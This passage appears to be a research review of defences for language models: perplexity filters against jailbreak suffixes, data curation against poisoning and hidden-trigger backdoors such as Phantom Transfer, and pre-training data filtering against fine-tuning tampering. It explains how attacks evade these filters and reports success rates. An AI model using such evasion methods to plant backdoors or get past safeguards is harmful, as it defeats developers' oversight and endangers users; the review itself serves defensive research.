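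Jain and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of optimising text. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole token, and GCG already needs 100,000 to a million times as much computation as a typical attack on an image. They said that the defence succeeded "with currently available optimizers" and left open whether someone would build better ones. Better search methods did follow, as they had for Feinman's randomised image detector.

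### Fluent attacks

By 2024 several attacks produced more natural text. AutoDAN starts from human-written jailbreak prompts, then recombines and rewords them, keeping the versions that work best. Like GCG, COLD-Attack searches for a suffix, but its objective also includes fluency.

Optimised strings also became easier to adapt to perplexity filters. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) tested a perplexity filter on two AI agents. Strings optimised without regard to the filter succeeded 24% of the time on one agent and 22% on the other. When the attackers took the filter into account, the rates rose to 76% and 61%. The filter detected none of the injections written in plain language.

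*TASO* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that alternates between improving a fluent template and improving a gibberish suffix. The attack succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama-2-7B, a small chatbot from Meta, with or without a perplexity filter. GCG's success rate with the filter was 0%.

That comparison is weak evidence about windowed filters, because Wang and colleagues averaged perplexity over the whole prompt. A long template could therefore dilute the suffix, just as the 90 ordinary tokens did in the example above. Their threshold of 400 was also probably too lenient. It came from Alon and Kamfonas, who had scored prompts with GPT-2, whereas Wang and colleagues used the newer Llama-3-8B. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexities from different language models are not comparable.

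*LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras et al., 2025) used a stricter filter, with a sliding ten-token window and a threshold that blocked only 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. It stopped AutoDAN completely, because the long templates contained short stretches of odd text that the average had hidden. It also stopped nearly all prompts from SAA, which joins a long template to an optimised suffix as TASO does, so TASO might well have failed too.

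LatentBreak replaces words in the request with near-synonyms, without adding a template or suffix. It keeps a replacement if it brings the chatbot's internal representation of the prompt closer to that of a harmless prompt and another model judges the meaning unchanged. For some of the chatbots, the table gives the percentage of 159 harmful requests that succeeded. "Older attacks" means the best of GCG, AutoDAN, SAA and GBDA.

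| Chatbot | Plain request, filter on | Older attacks, no filter | Older attacks, filter on | LatentBreak, no filter | LatentBreak, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 17.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.0 | 89.9 | 3.1 | 74.8 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3 | 94.3 | 2.5 | 54.7 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 | 28.3 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 57.9 | 0.0 | 10.7 | 8.2 |

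The perplexity filter lowered LatentBreak's success rate by only a few percentage points, even though the attack doesn't try to lower perplexity. Mura and colleagues expect that adding a perplexity penalty would make the attack stronger. Jain and colleagues had argued that defenders should concentrate on attackers who cannot see parts of the defence, such as the detection model. Hiding the filter would not have stopped LatentBreak, which never uses it. The attack does need access to the chatbot's internals, so it works directly only on models the attacker can download or otherwise inspect.

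LatentBreak was still weak against the Llama models. The attack in *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did much better on Llama-3-8B with a very short suffix. Older attacks push the chatbot towards a fixed opening that it is very unlikely to produce. This attack samples the chatbot's answers, picks a harmful one that the chatbot is already fairly likely to give, and adjusts the suffix to encourage that answer. It lengthens the suffix only when progress stalls. The suffixes averaged about three tokens, compared with 20 for the rival attacks.

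With a perplexity filter in place, the new attack succeeded 87% of the time, down from 100% without one. COLD-Attack succeeded 26% of the time and GCG 0%, but the filter explains little of COLD-Attack's low rate, which was only 35% without it. The comparison may somewhat overstate the new attack's advantage, because Xiu and colleagues judged success by the same five qualities that the attack uses to choose its target answers. But a short suffix has a clear advantage against the filter, because even if its three tokens were as improbable as random ones, a ten-token window would also contain seven ordinary tokens. With the log-probabilities from the earlier example, the window's perplexity would be about 45 instead of 2,981.

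### Strangeness and harm

These attacks work because a perplexity filter measures how unusual a prompt is, which is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2 perplexities of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". The typo raises perplexity far more than reversing the meaning does. Alon and Kamfonas found that a plain GPT-2 filter worked best with a threshold of about 1,000, which would block the sentence with the typo.

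A clearly worded request for something dangerous is ordinary text, so the filter lets it through. Vicuna-13B complied with 34% of the harmful requests in the table when asked directly, with or without the filter. The best of the older attacks succeeded only 3.1% of the time against the filtered chatbot, so an attacker would have done better to ask directly. The near-zero rates are therefore evidence that the filter catches those attacks, but not a measure of how safe the filtered chatbot is.

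Human-written jailbreaks exploit the same gap without any optimisation. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) reports an August 2026 audit that used fluent prompts from public sources, in which the filter flagged nothing in 3,000 records. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes scoring individual tokens in context. This should help to locate a strange passage, but it doesn't solve the problem, because a fluent jailbreak may not contain one.

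### Whether the filter is worth its cost

Defenders can reply that a perplexity filter doesn't have to stop every attacker. It takes little compute, only one pass of the prompt through a small model, and it does stop GCG in its original form. It also weakens some attacks that contain no gibberish. PAIR and TAP use one language model to rewrite requests until another complies, and their prompts tend to be wordy, with occasional odd stretches. In tests by Mura and colleagues, where neither attack was set up to evade the filter, the sliding filter reduced PAIR's success on the Qwen-7B chatbot from 56.6% to 18.9% and TAP's from 69.8% to 20.1%.

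This reply holds for people who run published attack software unmodified. But an unsophisticated attacker can instead copy a jailbreak that someone else wrote by hand. This takes less skill than running GCG, and the filter misses such jailbreaks.

Another reply is that the filter forces attackers into a harder search. The table partly supports this. On Llama-3-8B, the filter lowered the success rate of the best attack from 91.2% to 23.9%. Xiu and colleagues then reached 87% on the same chatbot, although with different requests and a different filter. Their attack took 3.7 hours for a full run over the test requests, compared with 16.1 hours for GCG. The filter did make attackers look for a new method, but once someone had published it, others could use it without extra effort.

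Perplexity filters also block harmless prompts, whether or not anyone attacks. Jain and colleagues found that their whole-prompt filter blocked 6.3% of ordinary instructions on average, and their windowed filter blocked 8.9%, reaching about 16% on one chatbot. Because of how they set the threshold, every instruction the whole-prompt filter blocked had higher perplexity than any of the harmful requests in AdvBench. They considered it "untenable" to turn away about one harmless prompt in ten. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) measured a perplexity filter's accuracy on harmless prompts at 88%, compared with 98% for its own safeguard and for Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content.

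The 0.5% rate in the LatentBreak tests is far lower, but the experimenters chose the threshold to produce that rate on those 600 prompts. The prompts came from general collections of instructions and conversations. People who write in code or in less common languages would probably have more of their prompts blocked.

Because attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false-positive rate can block more harmless prompts than attacks. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is an attack (an invented figure) and the filter catches every one. At a false-positive rate of 6.3%, it would block about 63 harmless prompts for each attack, and at 0.5%, about five.

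Jain and colleagues suggest sending prompts flagged by a perplexity filter to another defence instead of discarding them. A false alarm would then add a little time and computation, but the user would still get an answer. This makes the filter more practical, but fluent attacks would never reach the second defence because the filter doesn't flag them.

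## Tests of data curation against poisoned and harmful training text

A developer can also defend a model earlier, by curating its training text. Without knowing what an attacker has planted, the developer can remove examples that look anomalous, much as a perplexity filter does with prompts, or add clean text in the hope of outweighing the bad. Removing text about dangerous subjects is different because the developer has to decide in advance which subjects are dangerous.

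### Removing anomalous examples

Data sanitization is the removal of anomalous training examples. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five versions of it on linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, such as word counts, to choose between two classes. Each defence gave every training example an anomaly score and discarded the highest-scoring 5% of each class. Two of the scores measured distance from the class average, and a third measured distance from the nearest neighbours. The fourth measured how badly a classifier trained on all the data fitted the example, and the fifth measured how far the example departed from the main patterns in the data.

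Koh and colleagues tested data sanitization against an attacker who could add examples equal to 3% of the clean data and who knew that data, the training procedure and the test set. None of the existing attacks they tried evaded the filters, so a static test would have made data sanitization look sound. They then designed new attacks to evade those filters.

One idea from Koh and colleagues was to place the planted examples close together. Suppose a filter discards any example whose fifth-nearest neighbour is more than 1 unit away (an invented threshold). It would discard a single planted example 10 units from the rest of the data but keep six planted within 0.1 of one another, because each has five close neighbours. Clustering also helps against the filter that looks for badly fitted examples, since fitting a whole cluster reduces a classifier's training loss more than fitting one stray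 point. Koh and colleagues proved that, for common two-class linear classifiers and a fixed, convex set of permitted examples, an attacker can produce any classifier achievable with many scattered examples by placing the same number at just two points, one per class.

Clustering does not fool a filter based on class averages, because 3% of the data can barely move an average. But this stability lets the attacker work out in advance which examples the filter will accept. If F is that set, C the clean data, T the test set and L the classifier's error, the attacker looks for planted examples P that solve

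max over P ⊆ F of L(θ̂; T), where θ̂ = arg min over θ of L(θ; C ∪ P).

The search is slow because its inner part is the developer's own training, and every change to P changes the classifier. An attacker can speed it up by first picking a bad classifier, then looking for permitted examples that would lead training to it. These examples can fit the bad classifier well, so discarding badly fitted examples doesn't remove them.

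Adding 3% planted data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on emails sorted into spam and non-spam, and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. The attacks got past all five filters. Koh and colleagues gave their attacker more knowledge than most real attackers would have, and their planted emails were only lists of word counts, which might not correspond to any grammatical sentence. A person might therefore notice them, but few developers can read a whole training set. The weakness also extends beyond the classifiers they tested, because anomaly detectors are good at finding errors that arise independently, and an attacker can coordinate the planted examples.

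### Adding clean text: CTRL

CTRL, a 2024 method by Liu and colleagues, adds text instead of removing it. They observed that chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests assign lower perplexity to safe answers than to harmful ones. They reasoned that training on more low-perplexity text, even about ordinary subjects, would strengthen the chatbots' preference for safe answers.

CTRL has a language model rewrite a clean answer to a question from another perspective. It does this under 25 combinations of two settings that control how varied the output is, then scores each version for perplexity, readability and helpfulness. The readability score compares the order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech with that in more than 50,000 sentences written by people. For helpfulness, a language model rates the answer's relevance, clarity, comprehensiveness and usefulness. CTRL discards versions that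 are much less readable or helpful than before and, of the rest, keeps the three with the lowest perplexity. These become the starting points for another round, a procedure called beam search. After five rounds, the developer adds the best versions to the training data.

In the first test, Liu and colleagues trained chatbots on 2,000 questions and answers, of which 5% were explicitly harmful. Llama-3-8B then gave harmful answers to 81.5% of the test requests. When they added an equal amount of curated text, the rate fell to 23.5%. With 10,000 questions and answers, the rate fell from 74.2% to 13.7%. They present curation as a defence for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, but they simulated that stage by further training finished chatbots.

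The second test simulated an attacker who gains access to the chatbot after curation. Liu and colleagues curated a quarter of the 2,000 examples, trained the chatbot on the collection, and then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 50 harmful examples. The attack success rate on Llama-3-8B was 43.1%, compared with 95.2% without CTRL. On ChatGLM-6B, a smaller chatbot, it was still 83.5%, down from 100%.

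Liu and colleagues found that harmful text tended to overwhelm CTRL's effect when the attacker fine-tuned on more than a small number of examples, such as 50. This is a serious weakness, because an attacker who controls the fine-tuning can easily add examples. CTRL worked better when the harmful text was mixed into the developer's own data, where curated text making up 10% of the dataset still substantially weakened the effect of harmful text making up 20%.

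The attacker did not adapt to the curation in any of these tests. Both sets of harmful examples followed an earlier study of fine-tuning attacks. An adaptive attacker might look for harmful answers that have low perplexity for the chatbot, or for innocent-looking examples that weaken its safety training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that clean text can weaken safety training if it resembles harmful text in the model's internal representation. They expect low-perplexity text to help, but say that CTRL would also need a filter, which they had not finished.

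It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from low perplexity, because Liu and colleagues compared CTRL with no curation but not with rewritten answers chosen at random. *Buckle Up*, a later paper by the same team (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2024), reversed the rule by rewriting answers to raise their perplexity, as measured by a chatbot that harmful training had already jailbroken. Such a chatbot assigns higher perplexity to safe answers than to harmful ones, so both rules can favour safe-sounding text. But the later method also adds safety-related language to the answers, using a list of more than 500 words and phrases taken from research papers. This added language may affect the results more than raising or lowering perplexity does.

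The published version of the later method, in *Data to Defense* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), achieved up to 100% safe responses in the team's own tests. *Data to Defense* calls its curation "adaptive" because it can work on any text; the term does not refer to adaptive attacks. The attacker in *Buckle Up* knows the chatbot and its training settings but does not choose harmful examples in response to the curation.

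No one appears to have published an independent re-test of CTRL or any adaptive test of it. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) lists CTRL among the available defences, but *Booster* (2024) compares its rival method with three other published defences and not with CTRL. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that experiments on related methods have mainly used harmful data similar to the data the defences were built with, and that nobody has systematically tested them on other kinds.

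### Phantom Transfer

The strongest evidence on how curating text for language models fares against adaptive attackers comes from an attack based on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes it, a "teacher" model with some trait generates unrelated text, and a "student" model trained on that text sometimes acquires the trait. For example, a teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them names the cat as its favourite animal. The effect almost vanished when the student was a different kind of model from the teacher, so it seemed of little use to an attacker who could not choose the developer's model.

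Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, removed that restriction by replacing the numbers with short answers to ordinary questions. They used the 52,000 prompts in Alpaca, a public dataset for teaching models to follow instructions. They told the teacher to love a target (Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom), to let this show in its answers, and to be brief. They then deleted every example that matched any of roughly 100 patterns associated with the target, and every example in which another model, GPT-5.1-mini, detected any favourable sentiment in any of three readings.

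The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. The pro-UK version, for instance, included a request to explain what an API is, with the answer "A software intermediary."

Draganov and colleagues trained two open models, OLMo-2-13B and Gemma-3-12B, and two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, as students. They asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite country, president, religion or historical leader. When Gemma-3 had written the training data, the students named the target 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% after training on clean answers from the same model. The average was 37% when GPT-4.1 had written the data. The strength of the effect was hard to predict. GPT-4.1's pro-Stalin data had almost no effect, perhaps because GPT-4.1 would not adopt the role. In later tests, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%, while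 Gemma-4-12B named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%.

The experimenters tried 11 defences, including a control that removed examples at random. Some of the defences were "oracles", which used knowledge that no real developer would have. The table shows the average success of the attack after six of the defences, across the four targets and four students, with Gemma-3 as teacher.

| Defence | What the defender does | Attack success |
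|---|---|---|
| Random removal | drops 10% of the examples | 56% |
| Word frequency | removes examples with words unusually common compared with ordinary Alpaca answers | 52% |
| Word frequency, oracle | compares them with clean answers from the same teacher instead | 53% |
| AI judge | looks for suspicious themes in up to 1,000 examples, then removes every example that fits them | 53% |
| AI judge, oracle | gets a full description of the attack and its target, then removes suspect examples | 48% |
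| Paraphrasing | has another model rewrite every answer | 36% |

The attack's success rate was 51% with no defence and slightly higher after random removal, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The word-frequency filters and AI judges removed less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same proportion as they removed from clean data. But the basic versions of both caught every example in a standard backdoor dataset, where an odd word triggers the bad behaviour. An oracle judge using GPT-5 also caught all 2,070 examples of two other covert attacks without removing any of the clean examples mixed in.

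The other five defences were tested against the attack only on GPT-4.1 Mini. Four looked for clusters or outliers in a numerical representation of each example, and attack success rates remained between 30% and 82%. The fifth was a classifier trained on real poisoned examples for all four targets. It put examples in the correct one of five groups only 30–40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Even so, filtering with it stopped the pro-Stalin attack completely and cut the pro-Catholic attack's success rate from 66% to 34%. The poisoned examples therefore contain some trace that a detector can learn, at least if the defender already has thousands of labelled ones.

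The experiment's design partly explains the judge's failure. The attackers had used GPT-5.1-mini to delete everything it recognised as favourable to the target, and the defender then searched the remaining text with the same model. Koh and colleagues constrain their attacker similarly, allowing only examples that the filter will accept. Filtering with the defender's model is a fair adaptive attack, since a real attacker could also run the likely judge in advance. But the experiment does not show how a judge much better than the attacker's would do.

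The attackers did not prepare for paraphrasing in the same way, and it reduced their success by about a third compared with random removal. This is more than the "marginal" reduction Draganov and colleagues describe, but the students still named the target far more often than after clean training. Paraphrasing changed one reply in the pro-UK data from "Oh, love, how dreadful" to "Oh, dear, that's awful", which uses different words but keeps much the same tone.

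How the preference passes from teacher to student is still unknown. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations from their pre-training text, so subtle patterns of wording and framing point to the same target in each model. This would explain why the preference passes between different models and survives paraphrasing. It also fits their finding that open-ended questions transmit the preference better than questions with only a few reasonable answers. But it is hard to reconcile with another result. When they induced the preference by adjusting a teacher's internal activity, the teacher's answers openly favoured the target, yet in most cases students trained on those answers named the target or something similar less than 20% of the time.

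### Audits after training

A developer who misses the poison in the data can still look for its effects in the trained model. Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds of audit on student models trained to favour Reagan. Petri, an automated tool that uses one model to question another, hardly distinguished the poisoned students from an unpoisoned Gemma-3. On a ten-point scale of how much attention a model needed, Petri's default version scored the poisoned students between 6.2 and 7.8 and the clean model 6.4.

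Simple questions worked better. The auditors asked each student about its favourite thing and its loyalties, and GPT-5 judged whether something was wrong. It flagged all four poisoned students every time, but it also flagged the clean model 30% of the time. It was much worse at identifying the problem. Its explanations mentioned Reagan 40% of the time for GPT-4.1, but for OLMo-2 they never mentioned him or recognised that someone had steered the model's preferences. GPT-5 may therefore have flagged the students partly for other reasons. Having the model continue an answer that began with words such as "My loyalty is to" gave mixed results and was possible only on the two open models.

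These audits did worse when the preference depended on a trigger. To create this version, the experimenters also had a model told to favour Reagan reword the questions, while a teacher told to love Catholicism wrote the answers. They removed explicit references to both and mixed the result with an equal amount of clean data. The students then named Catholicism more often when a question mentioned Reagan, and neither the oracle judge nor paraphrasing prevented this. Direct questions flagged a problem between 0% and 80% of the time, depending on the student, and the judge never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism.

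An ordinary test of ability might have given a better warning in some cases. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, GPT-4.1 Mini scored 56% after training on Gemma-3's clean answers and 23–36% after training on its poisoned ones. But a developer would not normally have the clean version for comparison, and the gap was much smaller when GPT-4.1 wrote the training answers.

### Whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters

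Phantom Transfer became weaker when poisoned examples made up a smaller share of the training data, but their absolute number did not matter. In tests on Gemma-3, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that attacks needed about the same number of poisoned documents regardless of model size. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and included some documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by random text. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training text. With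 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

Both findings can be true because a trigger separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Imagine that training sets a chatbot's warmth towards Catholicism to the average of what its examples teach, with poisoned examples teaching 1 and clean ones 0. With p poisoned examples and c clean ones, the result is

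warmth = p / (p + c).

This gives a warmth of 0.4 both for 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 and for 4,000 among 10,000. With 2,000 among 10,000, the warmth falls to 0.2. Each clean answer weakens the poison's effect, because clean and poisoned examples both teach the chatbot how to answer ordinary questions.

A trigger lets the chatbot learn separate behaviour for prompts that contain it. Those prompts occur only in poisoned examples, so their average stays at 1 no matter how much clean text the developer adds. The chatbot still needs enough poisoned examples to learn the behaviour. Souly and colleagues suspect that it needs a certain number of successive training steps that include them.

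This explanation simplifies real training. In a related experiment, where a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the attack. Draganov and colleagues also did not test the explanation directly by varying the share of poison in the version of their attack that uses a trigger.

Diluting poisoned text with clean text can weaken an untriggered preference if the developer has enough text from a trusted source, but it is much less promising against a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, every dataset contained as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples, yet the model still learned to refuse without the trigger and comply when it was present. Tests of CTRL have used only harmful text without triggers, so they provide little evidence about how it would perform against this kind of attack.

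Each attack also has a practical weakness. The gibberish documents can work when they make up only a tiny share of the data, but a filter for improbable text would probably catch them, and it is not known whether the behaviour would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. Phantom Transfer is hard to detect, but most of its tests used datasets where every example was poisoned. An attacker would probably have to supply most of a developer's fine-tuning data, which a single contributor to a crowdsourced collection could not do.

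Most of the Phantom Transfer tests also measured only whether a model would name a favourite. In a smaller experiment, the attack made Llama-3.1-8B claim to be conscious 56% of the time, compared with 16% after clean training, but the tests did not cover attempts to make a model comply with harmful requests or write faulty code. All the datasets consisted of short answers, and nobody tested whether human reviewers would notice a pattern. The open-weight student models were trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the original subliminal learning effect to LoRA, so developers who adjust the whole model may be less exposed. Neither Draganov's team nor Souly's has demonstrated an attack that needs only a few examples and also hides them from a filter designed with knowledge of the attack.

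## Tests of removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can try to prevent misuse by removing a whole subject from the training text. Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place, so a jailbreak or further training can bring it out. If the model never learned the subject, an attacker can't extract that knowledge from it with any type of attack.

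This defence is attack-agnostic because the developer doesn't need to know whether an attacker will write a clever prompt or alter the model itself, but it targets a specific subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suspect in *Deep Ignorance* that the approach suits precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents. It seems to suit tendencies such as toxicity much less well, since a model doesn't need rare knowledge to be abusive. When they tested another team's models, those trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

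### Earlier safeguards for open models

Removing dangerous knowledge before training matters most for open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, the model's internal numbers. An attacker can discard any filter around such a model and fine-tune it on harmful text. Each step of fine-tuning adjusts the weights to fit one batch of examples.

Two defences that appeared in 2024 were supposed to withstand fine-tuning attacks. RepNoise trained a chatbot to turn its internal representations of harmful questions and answers into noise. TAR did something similar with text about weapons, then hardened the model against simulated attacks. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which introduced TAR, claimed that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

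Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-tested both defences on the models their designers had released. The RepNoise designers had always presented the fine-tuning examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the defended chatbot almost as harmful as the undefended one. TAR had reduced a chatbot's score on WMDP-Bio, a four-option test of weapons-related biology, to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. For each of three attacks from the original paper, the best of five runs raised the score above 60%, close to the chatbot's score before TAR.

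They also found that some attacks on TAR had failed because the defended model produced enormous gradients in the first few steps, which disrupted the fine-tuning. Starting the fine-tuning more gently avoided this, and the attack then succeeded reliably. As with gradient masking, TAR had hindered the attacker's search without removing what the attacker was looking for. Fine-tuning on biology text that TAR's designers had meant the model to retain also largely restored the score, although this text should not have reintroduced any removed knowledge.

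Later defences of this type have not done much better. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, and found at least one highly effective attack on every model. According to a review it cites, designers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best withstand several hundred. *TamperBench* focuses on models trained to refuse rather than models that lack the dangerous knowledge.

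### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter. They first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subjects that WMDP-Bio covers. The filter kept any training document with fewer than two of these terms. It ran the rest through a small classifier to select which to remove, so that harmless biology could stay. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more key terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

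"Deep Ignorance" trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the target subjects, with no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

The main attack fine-tuned each model on the 24,453 documents for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted substantially throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within a few dozen to several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, while the other safeguards had only suppressed it.

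However, the key terms came from the same documents as the attack text, so the experiment provides little evidence about subjects that the list covers less thoroughly.

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this. But no defence they tested, including filtering and circuit breaking together, resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

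O'Brien and colleagues reply that someone who can find a document can read it without the model's help. This is reasonable for simple facts. But they wrote the questions to be easy for a non-expert to answer from the abstract, so the test doesn't show whether a model could explain a paper the attacker would not understand.

### What the scores measure

WMDP-Bio is a proxy for dangerous knowledge, because its questions concern facts that are related to dangerous work but fairly harmless in themselves. A model can also do well without knowing those facts. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each answer separately without showing the model the other options.

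A model can also score low on a test despite having kept some of the knowledge. An early TAR model scored no better than guessing when Qi and colleagues used the standard test, which takes the model's answer from the probabilities it gives to the letters A to D. It scored above 45% when they asked the same questions in a chat format and read its full replies.

Even an accurate test of factual knowledge could underestimate or overestimate how much a model would help an attacker, because practical help with a weapon may depend on other abilities, such as interpreting images or using software tools.

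### Finer filters and active suppression

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and can miss short dangerous passages in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of related subjects such as biology. A classifier labelled each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides of it. In the most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder and did not train the model to predict the placeholder.

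After token filtering, the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. After document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. These figures describe the models before any attack, and fine-tuning restored the lost ability with far less training than they suggest. Rathi and Radford also compared the filters with RMU, a method that tries to erase knowledge after training. Matching the unfiltered model took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, though they measured answers to questions, not the prediction of medical text.

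In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and also trained the model to be bad at medicine. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens, and set aside the most strongly medical of these. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step in the opposite direction on the set-aside documents, making their text less probable. The ordinary steps helped it keep its other abilities.

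They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. For each model, they used the learning rate and schedule that reached this level with the fewest tokens. The table gives the tokens needed, in thousands. In this experiment, RMU was added to document filtering.

| Model size (million weights) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and RMU | DETER |
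|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 130 | 160 | 170 | 390 |
| 224 | 120 | 180 | 170 | 470 |
| 521 | 120 | 180 | 160 | 1,580 |
| 1,030 | 100 | 230 | 150 | 2,090 |

Attacking the largest model took over 20 times as many tokens with DETER as with document filtering alone. This advantage grew with model size, but Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once, and their largest had about a billion weights. On tests of medical knowledge, token filtering caught up with DETER by the end of the attack at the two largest model sizes.

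### The cost of relearning

These results measure how much training it takes to teach a model the missing subject, and none shows that an attacker cannot do it. In the DETER experiments, every model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart. The 100,000 tokens needed after document filtering are about the length of a novel, and the 2.09 million needed after DETER equal 0.01% of the tokens the model had already been trained on. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small.

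O'Brien and colleagues likewise say that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount", because an attacker who has the equipment and skill for 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing time. In their own experiments, on models trained on protein sequences, removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting them, but fine-tuning on the removed families restored almost all of the lost performance. The fine-tuning cost more for larger models, reaching about $80 for the largest, which had three billion weights.

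The estimate of $100 assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text may become the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material might be harder to assemble. If so, filtering would protect best against attackers without expert help. But researchers don't yet understand well how much poorer text weakens an attack, so nobody can yet estimate how much protection this provides.

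### Attacks by outsiders

Several outside teams have attacked filtered models. Two of them fine-tuned Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences whose training data excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms such as animals and plants). Black and colleagues (2025) trained it on the missing genomes and improved some abilities that could be misused, but Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well it would have done without filtering. Wei, Che and colleagues tested how far such training generalises in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025). After less than one GPU-hour of fine-tuning on related species, Evo 2 predicted the sequences of a species it had not seen about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. Generalising to more distant relatives was much harder, and in one case 2,000 fine-tuning steps brought no significant improvement.

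Wei and colleagues also trained simple linear models on Evo 2's internal activity, without changing Evo 2 itself. These models predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses about as well as a model trained without filtering. Evo 2 had evidently learned something relevant from other organisms, so attackers can sometimes extract useful knowledge about a subject even when its data was left out of training.

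Another outside attack used the strictly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* and exploited a feature of its architecture. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, changed the scale of some of its weights before fine-tuning. Language models decide which earlier words to attend to by multiplying a "query" by a "key". If W_Q and W_K are the weights that produce them from internal representations x and x′, then for any positive α,

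(αW_Q x) · (α⁻¹W_K x′) = (W_Q x) · (W_K x′).

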